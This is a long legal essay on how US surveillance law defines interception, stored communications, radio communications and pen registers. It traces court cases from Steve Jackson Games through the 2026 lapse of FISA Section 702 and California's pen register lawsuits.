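Steve Jackson Games, a publisher of role-playing games in Austin, Texas, ran an electronic bulletin board whose 365 users could send each other private mail. In 1990 the Secret Service was looking for people who had copied a telephone company's file about its emergency call system, and it suspected one of the publisher's employees. Agents obtained a warrant and seized the computer that ran the board, which held 162 unread private messages. The Secret Service denied that its agents had read and deleted the mail, but the trial court found that they had.

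The company and the users sued. The trial judge awarded each user $1,000 under the Stored Communications Act but held that the agents had not intercepted anything. Interception carried statutory damages of $10,000. The users appealed, arguing that anyone who seizes a message before the addressee receives it has intercepted it in the ordinary sense.

Barksdale, writing for the Fifth Circuit, rejected this argument. Congress had included "any electronic storage of such communication" in the definition of a wire communication but not in that of an electronic communication, so he inferred that an e-mail could not be intercepted while it was in storage. An earlier decision of the same court, about a tape recording, had also held that interception must happen at the same time as the communication. He also thought it unlikely that Congress would make officers meet the stricter wiretap rules to read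 stored mail, because stored mail can be searched by keyword, while an officer listening live can't know which messages will matter. The result is reasonable on these facts, since the mail was stored in mailboxes, the Stored Communications Act plainly covered it, and the users had already won under that Act.

*Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002) extended the rule to websites. Robert Konop, a pilot, ran a password-protected site that criticised his employer, and a vice-president of the airline got in with the permission of people who were entitled to use it. The Ninth Circuit first held that the Wiretap Act applied, then reheard the case and held that it did not, because an interception has to take place during transmission and Konop's pages were stored on a server. The court recognised that e-mail is also stored on its way, and found the argument that the Act must therefore cover such storage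 "not without appeal", but thought Congress had rejected it.

*Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) concerned stored e-mail. A lawyer in a commercial lawsuit subpoenaed the other side's Internet provider for every e-mail that anyone at the company had sent or received, with no limit on date or subject. The provider handed over a sample of 339 messages, most of them irrelevant and many personal or covered by lawyer-client privilege. Judge Alex Kozinski described the subpoena as "patently unlawful". The Ninth Circuit held that the provider's consent did not count because the lawyer had obtained it with an invalid document, just as a landlord's permission does not protect a burglar who got it by posing as a meter reader. The Wiretap Act claim failed under *Konop*.

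The harder question was whether the messages were still in "electronic storage", since the users had already received them. The Justice Department argued that a message leaves electronic storage once the addressee has opened it. Kozinski held that the provider's copy was a backup, which the user might need to download again, and that it made no difference whether anyone had read it. Congress wrote the definition when people downloaded their mail and kept it on their own computers. Once people began keeping their mail on the provider's server, it was no longer clear whether the server's copy was a backup or the original.

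### Copying mail on its way in

Bradford Councilman was vice-president of Interloc, a listing service for rare and out-of-print books. Interloc gave its book dealers e-mail addresses, so it was also their mail provider. According to the indictment, in January 1998 Councilman had employees rewrite the instructions for procmail, Interloc's mail delivery agent, so that before delivering any message from Amazon.com to a dealer, it put a copy in a mailbox Councilman could open. The program copied thousands of messages, and Interloc's staff read them to learn about competitors.

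Prosecutors charged Councilman with conspiring to violate the Wiretap Act. Both sides agreed that procmail acted on messages only while they were in the memory or on the hard disks of Interloc's computer, not while they were in the wires between computers. On that basis the trial judge dismissed the charge, and a First Circuit panel agreed, two to one. In *United States v. Councilman*, Judge Juan Torruella (2004) accepted that Councilman, unlike the Secret Service in Austin, had got the messages in real time, as they were being transmitted. But the messages were in "temporary, intermediate storage", and he thought the statute's wording decided the case. He wrote that modern technology may have "eviscerated" much of the Act's protection, but that only Congress could repair it.

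Under this reading, using a program to copy a message on the last few metres of cable before Interloc's building would have been a felony, but using it to copy the same message milliseconds later, on the machine at the end of the cable, was not an interception. The Stored Communications Act probably would not have covered the copying either, because it exempts conduct that the service provider authorises, and Interloc was the provider. Anyone who ran a mail service could thus have read its customers' incoming mail without breaking either statute.

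The full court reheard the case and reversed by five votes to two. Lipez, who had dissented from the panel's decision, wrote for the majority. He thought the missing words proved little, because Congress had written the wire definition in 1968 and only amended it since, but had drafted the electronic definition from scratch in 1986. Congress had also listed four exceptions to the electronic definition, and storage was not among them.

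Lipez also found out why Congress had included the storage clause. It was not in the bill that the House passed, but a Senate committee later added it to the definition of wire communication, and Leahy's explanation to the Senate mentioned voice mail. Without the clause, a recorded telephone message would have had only the weaker protection for stored communications. Nobody in Congress suggested that the clause would take e-mail out of the Wiretap Act for the moments it spent in a machine. Lipez wrote that on Councilman's reading a message would stop being an electronic communication for very short intervals and then suddenly become one again. In 2001 Congress deleted the clause and moved voice mail to the Stored Communications Act.

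Lipez's history is convincing, but it takes considerable research to find, and a criminal statute is supposed to warn people beforehand. Councilman argued that he had no fair warning. The majority answered that the statute was ambiguous but not "grievously" so, as it must be for a defendant to get the benefit of the doubt. Torruella, now in dissent, still maintained that no interception had taken place. The trial judge and two of the first three appeals judges had read the Act as Councilman's lawyers did, so a book dealer could hardly have been expected to read it differently.

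Nothing in the case suggests that Interloc copied mail on the server to escape the Wiretap Act. The mail was already there. The Act fit e-mail poorly because the technology had changed. In 1968 an eavesdropper could tell the line from the equipment at its end, but store-and-forward transmission removed that distinction, and the engineers who designed it did so for reasons unrelated to the Act.

The full court did not decide whether interception has to coincide with transmission, since the messages were still on their way when procmail copied them. The Seventh Circuit faced a closer case in *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010). An Internal Revenue Service employee had set his supervisor's mail program to forward him a copy of everything she received. He argued that each message was copied only after it had arrived. Judge Frank Easterbrook replied that the copies were made within about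 a second of arrival, which was contemporaneous by any standard, and that a message travelling in packets can be in transit and in storage at the same time. After these two decisions, a gap of milliseconds between arrival and copying matters much less. Neither decision covers someone who logs into a mailbox every evening and reads the day's mail, which most courts treat as access to stored messages.

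### The 180-day rule

Police access to stored mail also depends on how long it has been stored. Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators need a warrant for the contents of a message that has been in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For an older message, they can use a subpoena, which involves no judge, or a court order that requires less evidence than a warrant. With either one, they are supposed to notify the customer first, but they can postpone the notice.

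Treating e-mail older than six months as abandoned made some sense in 1986. Storage was expensive, and people usually collected their mail and kept it on their own machines or on paper. The Office of Technology Assessment had found that e-mail companies kept copies mainly for billing and in case a customer lost a message. A House committee reasoned that a message still on the company's computer after six months was more like a business record in someone else's files than like a letter. In 2004, Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free storage and encouraged users never to delete anything. By then, an old message was more likely to be one that somebody had kept on purpose.

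A court dealt with the rule before Congress did. Steven Warshak's company sold Enzyte, a herbal pill, and charged customers for refills they had not ordered. In October 2004 investigators asked his Internet provider to preserve his e-mail, including future messages, and not to tell him. In 2005 they obtained about 27,000 messages with a subpoena and then a court order, and he learned of it only the following year. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010) the Sixth Circuit held that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his e-mail, as people do in letters and telephone calls. It compared the provider to a post office and reasoned that the provider's ability to read the mail did not end that expectation. The government therefore needed a warrant for messages of any age, and the statute was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed otherwise. The court still let prosecutors use the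 e-mail because the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith.

The request to preserve future mail is the clearest sign of avoidance in this part of the law. The investigators had the provider save each message as it came in and later collected the copies as stored mail, so they never copied a message in transit. Because the law treats moving and stored messages differently, they got much of what a wiretap would have given them, without a wiretap order. Judge Damon Keith objected to this in a separate opinion.

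*Warshak* binds federal courts in only four states, but the large e-mail companies soon began asking for a warrant everywhere. In 2013 a Justice Department official told a House subcommittee that there was no principled basis for treating older e-mail differently. In April 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for the Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for e-mail of any age. The Securities and Exchange Commission and other civil agencies, which can issue subpoenas but not apply for warrants, wanted an exception. In the Senate, the sponsors dropped the bill rather than accept a proposed amendment that would have let the FBI obtain more Internet records without a court order. The House passed the bill again in 2017, but it again failed to become law. The 180-day wording was still in the statute in 2025.

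This complicates Ohm's argument that the government has to return to Congress when surveillance laws become outdated. In his example, a power lapsed when technology changed, but here the power grew because a rule meant for abandoned copies came to cover most people's correspondence. The agencies that gained from the rule had no reason to ask for a new one. After *Warshak*, the companies' practice removed most of the harm, which also reduced much of the pressure to correct the statute.

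### Live video and the breadth of "intercept"

The 1986 definition now has the opposite problem, which is that it is too broad. Interception means acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, and that describes almost everything people do online. In the prosecution of Timothy Burke, a Florida journalist, a court had to consider whether watching YouTube counts as interception.

Burke found login details for a platform that television companies used to send live video, and recorded raw footage from Fox News, including unaired parts of an interview with the musician Ye. In 2024 a grand jury charged him with computer fraud, conspiracy and seven counts under the Wiretap Act. The government argued that it only had to prove he had intentionally acquired a communication using a device. The Act has more than twenty exceptions, such as one for a party to the communication and one for electronic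 communications "readily accessible to the general public", but on this view a defendant had to raise them himself. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle at first agreed. When Burke argued that this reading violated the First Amendment, she invited outside groups to answer three questions. She asked whether online video containing a human voice is a wire communication, an electronic communication or both, whether the Act's basic ban covers a person who watches a streamed video or visits a public web page, and whether the First Amendment requires the government to disprove the exceptions.

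The classification matters because the exception for publicly accessible material applies only to electronic communications. Under a literal reading of the Act, a live interview looks like a wire communication because it contains the human voice. The brief from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a research group, pointed out that no court had ruled on the point, though a court in Texas had treated prison video calls as wire communications. EPIC proposed distinguishing a video call, which is like a telephone call, from a one-way stream, which is a transfer of data that happens to include voices. The government argued for splitting a stream into its sound and its picture. In its September 2025 ruling in *United States v. Burke* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida leaned towards EPIC's answer, because an appeals court had already held that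 satellite television signals, which also carry sound and pictures, are electronic communications.

The government argued that the Act did not reach ordinary viewers because its definition of "device" excludes equipment used "in the ordinary course of its business". But Congress wrote that exclusion in 1968 for "any telephone or telegraph instrument, equipment or facility". Mizelle noted that the government never explained how a laptop, a smart television or a Bluetooth speaker is a telephone or telegraph instrument, and she doubted that even a smartphone was one. The ban covered new technology because Congress had worded it by function, while the exclusion remained limited to the two technologies it named. An appeals court in New York had avoided this result in 2005 by reading "telephone or telegraph" as not modifying "equipment" and "facility". Mizelle thought the grammar ruled that out,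 and added that watching a video at home isn't business in any case.

The government also argued that the Act restricts only acquiring a communication and that eyes and ears are not devices, so watching does not break the law. She replied that, by this logic, the state could forbid people to take a leaflet as long as it let them read it.

EPIC's solution was to treat interception as something only a third party can do. When someone plays a video, the communication is the transfer from the server to the viewer's computer, so the viewer is a party to it. Mizelle reached a similar result through the exceptions. She kept the broad statutory definition but relied on the ordinary meaning of "intercept", to seize something on its way to someone else, in deciding what the prosecution must prove. Her ruling makes prosecutors, rather than the defendant, responsible for proving whether the defendant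 was an outsider to the communication and, if it was electronic, whether the public could easily access it. To bring the charges, they must allege that the defendant was an outsider and that any electronic communication was not easily accessible. The indictment alleged neither, so she dismissed the wiretap counts but left prosecutors free to file them again.

The government appealed, but on 9 September 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office moved to dismiss its own appeal (*United States' Unopposed Motion to Dismiss Appeal*, 2026). A month later a grand jury returned a new indictment. Its wiretap counts allege that the system "was not configured" to be readily accessible to the public and that Burke was not a party to the communications. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, which records cases against journalists, listed the trial for 7 December. Keys (2026) reports in *Fox News leaker seeks permanent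 end to wiretap case* that Burke's lawyers asked the court in November to dismiss the wiretap counts permanently. They argue that the prosecutors added the missing words but no new facts, and that Burke did no more than someone who works out the address of an unlisted YouTube video.

Whether he was a party is still open. His computer asked the server for the stream and the server sent it, which makes him a party on EPIC's account. But he used someone else's password, and Mizelle had only "ordinary public videos and webpages" in mind when she wrote that a viewer is a party. Timing also matters, because federal courts in Florida require an interception to capture an electronic communication in transit, as a live feed always is. If the networks' footage had been stored on the server as a finished recording, the same login and download would probably have fallen under the Stored Communications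 Act instead.

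## Cordless phones, Wi-Fi and foreign intelligence, where the law turned on wire or radio

Congress has made a message's legal protection depend on whether it travels by wire or by radio. The medium seemed a reasonable proxy for privacy because an eavesdropper has to tap a wire, while anyone nearby with a receiver can pick up a radio signal. But a single call or message often uses both, and carriers change the mixture for cost and convenience.

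### The cordless phone's last few metres

A cordless phone has a base unit, which plugs into the telephone line, and a handset, which exchanges low-power radio signals with the base. The Wiretap Act's 1986 definition of a wire communication covered any call carried even partly by wire, so it would have covered the whole of a cordless call. Congress therefore excluded "the radio portion of a cordless telephone communication" between the handset and the base unit (Congressional Record, 1986). It also excluded the radio link from the new category of electronic communications.

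The reason appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986). People could pick up some cordless phone calls on an ordinary AM radio, and the committee did not want to make that a crime.

Suppose a woman uses a cordless phone to call her doctor, who answers on a desk telephone. Someone who clips a recorder onto the line outside her house commits a federal felony, but someone who hears the same words on a radio scanner in a parked car commits no federal crime. The scanner also picks up the doctor's voice, because the base unit sends it to her handset by radio, and he has no way of knowing that she is on a cordless phone.

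In *US v. Carr*, agents listened to calls from a house with a cordless phone in the kitchen and an ordinary one in the bedroom. The defendants argued that some of the calls were wire communications because nobody had been using the cordless handset. The court found that the agents could hear calls only when the cordless phone was broadcasting, so everything they overheard was radio and neither statutory category covered it.

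Congress did protect cellular calls in 1986, although a modified scanner could pick those up as well. The exclusion for cordless phones was supposed to reflect how easily an outsider could listen, but it was defined by the radio link, so it still applied as manufacturers made the phones harder to overhear, including one model that changed channel every few milliseconds. In *United States v. Smith* (1992), a federal appeals court suggested that the Fourth Amendment might protect some cordless calls, depending on the phone's technical features, but few callers could have worked out whether their own calls qualified.

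Congress repealed the exclusion in 1994, eight years after enacting it, in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. The Department of Justice's *Definition—"Electronic Communication"*, an entry in its manual for prosecutors, confirms that the radio link is now protected. The fix was simple because the general definitions already covered the call once the exception was gone.

### Street View and the meaning of "radio communication"

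Between 2007 and 2010, the cars that photographed streets for Google's Street View also carried Wi-Fi antennas. Google wanted the names and hardware numbers of nearby networks, which can be used to locate phones. But the software also stored data sent over unencrypted networks as the cars passed, including e-mails, passwords and documents. Google collected about 600 gigabytes of this data in more than thirty countries. It apologised in May 2010, and people with unencrypted home networks sued under the Wiretap Act.

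Google relied on the Act's exception for electronic communications that are "readily accessible to the general public". The Act defines that phrase only for a "radio communication", which counts as readily accessible unless it is scrambled, encrypted or one of a few other protected types. Wi-Fi uses radio waves and the plaintiffs had not encrypted their networks, so if Wi-Fi traffic was a radio communication, Google had not violated the Act.

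The case therefore depended on the meaning of "radio communication", which the Act does not define. Bybee (2013), in *Joffe v. Google, Inc.*, wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the term ordinarily means "a predominantly auditory broadcast". That includes AM and FM stations, citizens band radio and walkie-talkies, but not television, which has pictures, or landline telephones, which do not broadcast. Most of what Google's cars collected was not sound, so the encryption test did not apply to it.

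Bybee pointed out that Congress often lists radio and television separately, and that the Wiretap Act uses a different phrase, "communication by radio", when it means anything sent by radio waves. His most persuasive argument was about the consequences of Google's reading. If someone with an encrypted network e-mailed a private document to a lawyer whose own Wi-Fi was open, a stranger outside the lawyer's office could lawfully capture the document as it arrived, and the sender could do nothing to prevent it. Congress had made the exception mainly for hobbyists who come across other people's broadcasts while turning a dial, but people don't capture e-mail by accident with a packet sniffer, a program that records the traffic on a network.

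Google's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2014), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, relied on how telecommunications law uses the term "radio communication". The Communications Act of 1934 defined it as the transmission by radio of writing, pictures and sounds "of all kinds", and the Wiretap Act seems to treat pagers that display text as radio. Google also argued that a packet carrying voice is indistinguishable in the air from a packet carrying text.

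The petition raised a problem for television that Judge Mizelle faced eleven years later with online video. A programme that contains speech may be a wire communication, and the exception for accessible electronic communications would then not cover it. A separate exception covers radio communications meant for the general public, but it does not help viewers if television is not radio.

Google's reading fits the engineering and gives a clear test, but it removes protection from private email because of a router setting. Bybee's reading protects the email, but it does so by making the law depend on whether a transmission is mostly sound, which resembles the "aural" limit that Congress removed in 1986.

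In 1991 a task force set up by Senator Leahy warned that wireless modems would have no protection unless users paid for encryption. Congress added protection for wireless data in 1994 and deleted it in 1996. Google inferred that the 1996 Congress had meant to leave unencrypted wireless data open to anyone. Bybee replied that nobody had recorded a reason for the deletion. The 1994 wording also treated electronic communications as a kind of radio communication, whereas the Act treats radio communications as a kind of electronic communication, so Congress may only have been correcting that mistake.

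### Whether open Wi-Fi is readily accessible

A federal judge in Illinois had reached the opposite result a year earlier by applying the undefined phrase. Innovatio, which owned Wi-Fi patents, was suing hotels, coffee shops and other businesses that offered Wi-Fi, and wanted to collect evidence by capturing traffic on their premises. In *In re Innovatio IP Ventures, LLC Patent Litigation*, Holderman (2012) assumed without deciding that the special test for radio communications did not apply, then asked whether traffic on an open network was readily accessible in the ordinary sense. Innovatio's capture device cost $698, a more basic one cost $198, and the software to read the results was free. He concluded that the exception applied because anyone with a laptop and this equipment could capture the traffic.

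Holderman accepted that most people did not know this and still expected privacy in a coffee shop. He thought their expectation irrelevant because the exception depends on what the public can access, regardless of what people know. He also wrote that he might have decided differently five or ten years earlier, when the equipment was harder to find. "Readily accessible" is function-based wording, and protection under it shrinks as tools get cheaper, as it may under the Supreme Court's "general public use" condition for thermal imagers.

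The Ninth Circuit at first rejected this view too. Its September 2013 opinion held that Wi-Fi traffic was neither a radio communication nor readily accessible in the ordinary sense, but the judges deleted the second holding when they amended the opinion that December. *Google Street View Class Action Survives*, a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, takes the deletion as a sign that the judges had come to doubt that holding. The two courts therefore disagree less than their results suggest. Neither applied the encryption test to Wi-Fi, and only Holderman's ruling still decides whether Wi-Fi is readily accessible in the ordinary sense.

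Bybee also left open whether a mobile phone call is a broadcast, which he called a "close question," and how to classify a radio station that a listener streams over Wi-Fi. EPIC's *Ben Joffe v. Google* records that the Supreme Court turned down Google's petition. The parties later settled for $13 million, so the appeals court never had to return to the accessibility question. The statute's wording has not changed, but encryption has since become routine on home networks and most websites, and it protects people more reliably than either ruling.

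### Four definitions in the foreign intelligence law

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) regulates spying for intelligence purposes inside the United States. The government must generally show a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This rule applies only to "electronic surveillance", which Congress defined in four ways. The Act's term "United States person" includes citizens and permanent residents.

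| Definition | What the government acquires | Where people or equipment must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wire or radio communications of a particular, known United States person whom it is intentionally targeting | The target is in the United States |
| 2 | Wire communications, without any party's consent | At least one party is in the United States, and so is the point of collection |
| 3 | Radio communications, acquired intentionally | The sender and all intended recipients are in the United States |
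| 4 | Other information, such as speech picked up by a hidden microphone | The device is in the United States |

The first, third and fourth definitions also apply only where someone has a reasonable expectation of privacy and the police would need a warrant. A communication counts as a wire communication only while a wire or cable is carrying it.

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) is targeting a man in London who calls his sister in Chicago. If the call crosses the Atlantic by satellite and the NSA takes the signal from the air, none of the definitions applies, because the sister is not the target, the call is not on a wire, and one party is abroad. If the call comes by undersea cable and the NSA taps the cable where it comes ashore in New Jersey, the second definition applies and the government needs an order. If the NSA taps the same cable off the coast of Ireland, that definition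 does not apply, although the sister's privacy is the same in all three cases.

### The fibre argument and Kris's answer

In 2007 the Bush administration asked Congress to rewrite these definitions. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, argued that in 1978 almost all local calls went by wire and almost all international calls went through the air, and that this had since reversed. Fibre-optic cables now carried international traffic, much of it through the United States, and people made local calls on mobile phones. The government therefore needed court orders to spy on foreigners abroad, whom Congress had meant to leave outside the Act. Wainstein described the medium as a proxy during the same campaign.

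David Kris, a former Justice Department official who later headed its National Security Division, challenged this history in a 2007 Brookings working paper, *Modernizing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. Telephone cables had crossed the Atlantic since 1956, and in the 1970s they still carried a substantial share of international calls alongside the satellites. Congress knew this when it wrote the second definition. It deliberately left out the NSA's radio collection, which some members expected to deal with in a later law.

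The dispute affects what needed repair. If Congress had meant to leave international calls outside the Act, the move to fibre brought in calls the Act was not meant to cover. If Congress had chosen to protect calls on wires in the United States, the move only brought more calls under a protection it intended. On Kris's evidence the first account is too simple, though he agreed that the Act needed changes. He thought e-mail gave the government a better argument. A telephone number usually indicates a country, but the owner of a mailbox may read it anywhere, so an agency intercepting a message often can't tell whether one party is in the United States.

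McConnell's account of local calls also had a gap. Calls between two people in the United States kept their protection when they moved to mobile phones, because the third definition covers them. The change exposed international calls. If the sister in Chicago rings London on a mobile phone and the NSA picks up the signal between her phone and the mast, the call is radio with one party abroad. Under the Act's wording, this is not electronic surveillance unless she is the target, although the Fourth Amendment might still protect her. The administration's case for modernising the law focused on calls that had become harder to collect.

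### Section 702 and the companies it compels

Congress left the four definitions in place, but the Protect America Act of August 2007 provided that they did not cover surveillance directed at a person reasonably believed to be outside the United States. That temporary law expired the following February. In July 2008 Congress replaced it with amendments that included section 702, which let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States.

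The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certified their procedures for choosing targets and handling the results. The court reviewed the procedures and could approve collection for up to a year without seeing individual targets. The government could then direct companies to help.

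Section 702 made protection depend on the target's nationality and location, which the administration said had been Congress's concern all along. In the example, the sister's half of the London call now went into the government's files whether the call came by satellite or cable, and the debate shifted to whether the FBI needed a warrant to search those files for her name.

The power also depended on which companies the government could compel. The 2008 law listed them under the term "electronic communication service provider", which covered telecommunications carriers, e-mail and cloud companies, and any other communication service provider with access to communications in transit or in storage. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company did not fit the list, and the court that hears its appeals agreed in 2023. The published opinions omit the company's name and business, but the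 *New York Times* later reported that it ran a data centre. The judges left any change to Congress.

Congress made the change in April 2024, when it renewed section 702 for two years. The list now included any other "service provider" with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. A provider no longer had to offer a communication service or have access to the communications themselves. Congress excluded homes, hotels and similar lodgings, restaurants and community facilities such as libraries.

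Critics replied that almost every business has such equipment. An office landlord has access to the tenants' routers, and a gym or a dentist's surgery has its own Wi-Fi. The new wording also covered a provider's employees and "custodians", so Senator Ron Wyden, who opposed the measure, warned that the government could enlist the people who clean or guard a building. The four exclusions support the critics' reading, since a restaurant would need an exclusion only if the general wording covered it. The Justice Department promised in writing to use the definition only for the type of company in the court case. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the intelligence committee, promised to narrow the text, but the change did not become law.

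Secrecy partly explains the definition's breadth. A mechanism-based amendment could have added "data centres" to the list, but naming the type of company would have revealed what the courts had concealed. So the drafters described a function in broad terms. The government returned to Congress within a year of losing its appeal, as Ohm would want, but the public could not know what problem the new words were meant to solve, and most members of Congress had to vote without being able to discuss it openly.

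### The lapse of 2026

Because the previous renewal was for two years, section 702 came up again in April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, which, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), added criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements about searches for Americans' data. The Senate did not take it up, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that both chambers instead agreed on another 45 days. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) recounts that Democratic support then collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a federal mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. A Senate vote to advance an extension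 failed on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

Congress had to hold this debate because of an expiry date it had set two years earlier, and the wording of the provider definition was a minor part of the debate. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* asked Congress to revise the definition and require a court order for searches about Americans. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition and add a warrant requirement, and a House bill, H.R. 8035, would restore the old law unchanged.

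Collection continued after June because existing court orders stay in force until they expire, which Sledge says will happen on 17 March 2027. Companies must still obey directives issued under those orders, so the 2024 definition continues to matter. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the power. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), Congress had not decided by 18 November whether to include the renewal in its annual defence bill. If it passes nothing by March, the 1978 rules will again govern collection inside the United States. The government would once more have to show a judge that the London man was probably a foreign power's agent before taking his call from a cable in New Jersey, but it could still take the same call from a satellite without a judge's approval.

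## Pen registers, a definition rewritten from device to function

Congress defined a pen register by its mechanism in 1986 and by its function in 2001, so the federal law on pen registers allows an unusually direct comparison between the two kinds of definition. *Explaining pen register* (Rijo, 2026) traces the name to Samuel Morse's 1840 telegraph patent, which described a register that marked paper tape with a pen. Telephone companies later used the name for equipment that recorded the numbers a customer dialled but not the conversation.

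After *Smith v. Maryland* held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect dialled numbers, Congress regulated pen registers in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The statute makes it a crime to use one without a court order, but a judge must issue the order if a government lawyer certifies that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation.

### A device attached to a telephone line

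The 1986 definition, which still appears in the amendment notes to the U.S. Code, covered a device that recorded the numbers dialled or otherwise sent over "the telephone line to which such device is attached". It therefore specified both the kind of information recorded and where the device had to be.

In 1995 a narcotics team in Orange County, California, wanted to use a digital analyser to find out which phones its suspects were using. The device is a receiver that picks up the signals a mobile phone exchanges with its network. The Justice Department's *Electronic Surveillance Manual* explains that such equipment can make a switched-on phone register its telephone number and serial number.

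A federal magistrate judge denied the first application for an order because it did not explain who would operate the analyser or how they would limit it to the suspects' phones. When the government reapplied, the same judge held in *Matter of Application of US* (Edwards, 1995) that the analyser was not a pen register because the agents would not attach it to a telephone line. They therefore needed no order under the statute, and after *Smith* they needed no warrant either. Edwards also declined to issue an order, partly because the device could pick up the phones of people nearby.

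This was drift, because nobody had built the analyser to escape the definition, and the agents had asked for an order they turned out not to need. The ruling also complicates Ohm's argument that a lapsed definition sends the government back to Congress. He says the old wording applied easily to mobile phones, which was true when a telephone company recorded the numbers. When police used their own receiver, the lapse left them with no rule to follow, so they had no reason to ask Congress for a new one.

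Investigators usually need a provider's help to record Internet traffic, and a pen register order obliges the provider to give it. If the statute did not cover the Internet, investigators could lose that help. The civil liberties group CDT (2000) pointed out in April 2000 that the definition referred only to numbers on a telephone line, and that Congress had written it before ordinary people had Internet access.

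### "Device or process"

Section 216 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law on 26 October 2001, removed the references to numbers and the telephone line from the definition of a pen register. A pen register is now a "device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" transmitted by the instrument or facility from which a communication is sent. The information must not include the contents of the communication. The word "process" covers software running on an ordinary computer, and "facility" is broad enough to cover an e-mail account.

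| What someone records | 1986 wording | 2001 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers dialled on a landline, at the telephone company | Covered | Covered |
| A mobile phone's number, picked up by radio | Not covered, according to Edwards | Covered, in the Justice Department's view |
| The addresses to which an e-mail account sends messages | Doubtful | Covered |
| A search query inside a web address | Doubtful | Excluded as contents, though it is part of an address |
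| A website visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the Internet | Doubtful | Disputed, under California's copy of the wording |

The change worked for the analyser as supporters of function-based definitions would expect, because a device without a wire no longer falls outside the definition. But the safeguard that came with it was only a lawyer's certificate. In 2015 the Justice Department adopted a policy that its agents should generally get a warrant before using such equipment, though the statute still did not require one.

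### A search query inside an address

The 2001 wording depends on separating addressing information from contents. This is usually easy for a telephone call, because the caller dials first and talks afterwards. But people also press keys after a call connects, for example to enter a bank account number, so a device that records every key also records some of the contents. In 1994 Congress told the government to use reasonably available technology to limit what it recorded, but CDT reported six years later that the FBI had admitted no such technology existed.

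On the web the two are much harder to separate. Suppose a woman types "bankruptcy lawyer" into a search engine. Her browser then requests a web address with three parts:

- "search.example", the name of the search company's computer
- "/results", the page she wants
- "?q=bankruptcy+lawyer", her query

The browser looks up the IP address for the domain name and puts it on the outside of each packet it sends. That address does the same job as a dialled telephone number, so an investigator with a pen register order may record it. The search query is also technically part of an address, because the search company's computer uses it to decide which page to send back, but it is what the user wanted to say to the search engine. In 2001 Congress gave "contents" in the pen register statute the meaning it has in the Wiretap Act, which covers any information about the substance or meaning of a communication,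 including a search query.

The middle part of the address is harder to classify. "/results" reveals nothing, but if she follows a link to "/how-to-file-for-bankruptcy", the page name reveals what she is reading. In 2005 a federal magistrate judge in Massachusetts ordered Internet providers not to hand over search queries, file names or file paths, even when they were also addressing information.

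The U.S. Code (2024) still contains the duty to filter, which now requires agencies to use reasonably available technology that restricts recording to dialling, routing, addressing and signalling information. The limit therefore depends on how well someone configures a filter, whereas a machine that only counted dial pulses could not have recorded speech. Encryption has since done part of the filtering, because it hides everything after the site name in a web address from anyone watching the network. It does not hide the page address from software running inside the page, and the California lawsuits arose from such software.

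### California copies the definition

Until 2015 California had no statute allowing its police to use pen registers. Assembly Bill 929, which took effect in January 2016, created one and required police to show probable cause, a stricter test than the federal one. The definition of a pen register in the California Penal Code's *Section 638.50* (2023) is nearly identical to the federal definition. Section 638.51 forbids anyone to install or use a pen register or a trap and trace device without a court order. A trap and trace device records where incoming communications come from.

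The legislature put these sections in the California Invasion of Privacy Act, the state's 1967 law on wiretapping and recording, which already let anyone injured by a violation sue for $5,000 per violation without proving a financial loss. Federal law gives individuals no right to sue over pen registers, so for years only prosecutors could have tested how broadly the wording applied. In California, every visitor to a website became a possible plaintiff. If each visitor counts as one violation, a site with a thousand Californian visitors faces a claim for $5 million.

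The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) later concluded that the legislature had given "little, if any, thought" in 2015 to online activity or to the right to sue. Congress had intended its 2001 wording to cover the Internet, but California adopted that wording with the police in mind and attached a penalty designed for people who secretly record conversations.

The lawsuits began to succeed with *Greenley v. Kochava*. Kochava, an Idaho company that measures mobile advertising, supplied a software kit that developers built into their apps. The plaintiff alleged that the kit secretly collected data about him and used it to build a "fingerprint" that identified him. Kochava argued that its kit was not a pen register, but in July 2023 Judge Cynthia Bashant refused to dismiss the claim. She explained, as quoted by the law firm Benesch, that courts should focus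 "less on the form of the data collector and more on ...". She decided that a "process" could be software that identifies people, collects data about them and links the data "through unique fingerprinting".

This clearly states how a function-based definition works, but the definition does not mention fingerprinting. Someone can identify people without recording addressing information, and vice versa. According to Midpage's case summary, *Greenley v. Kochava, Inc*, Bashant also allowed a wiretapping claim that treated the search terms collected by the same software as contents. The software could therefore be a pen register for some of the data and a wiretap for the rest. A federal court later reasoned that a device can collect more than the four kinds of information in the definition and still be a pen register, unless the extra information is contents.

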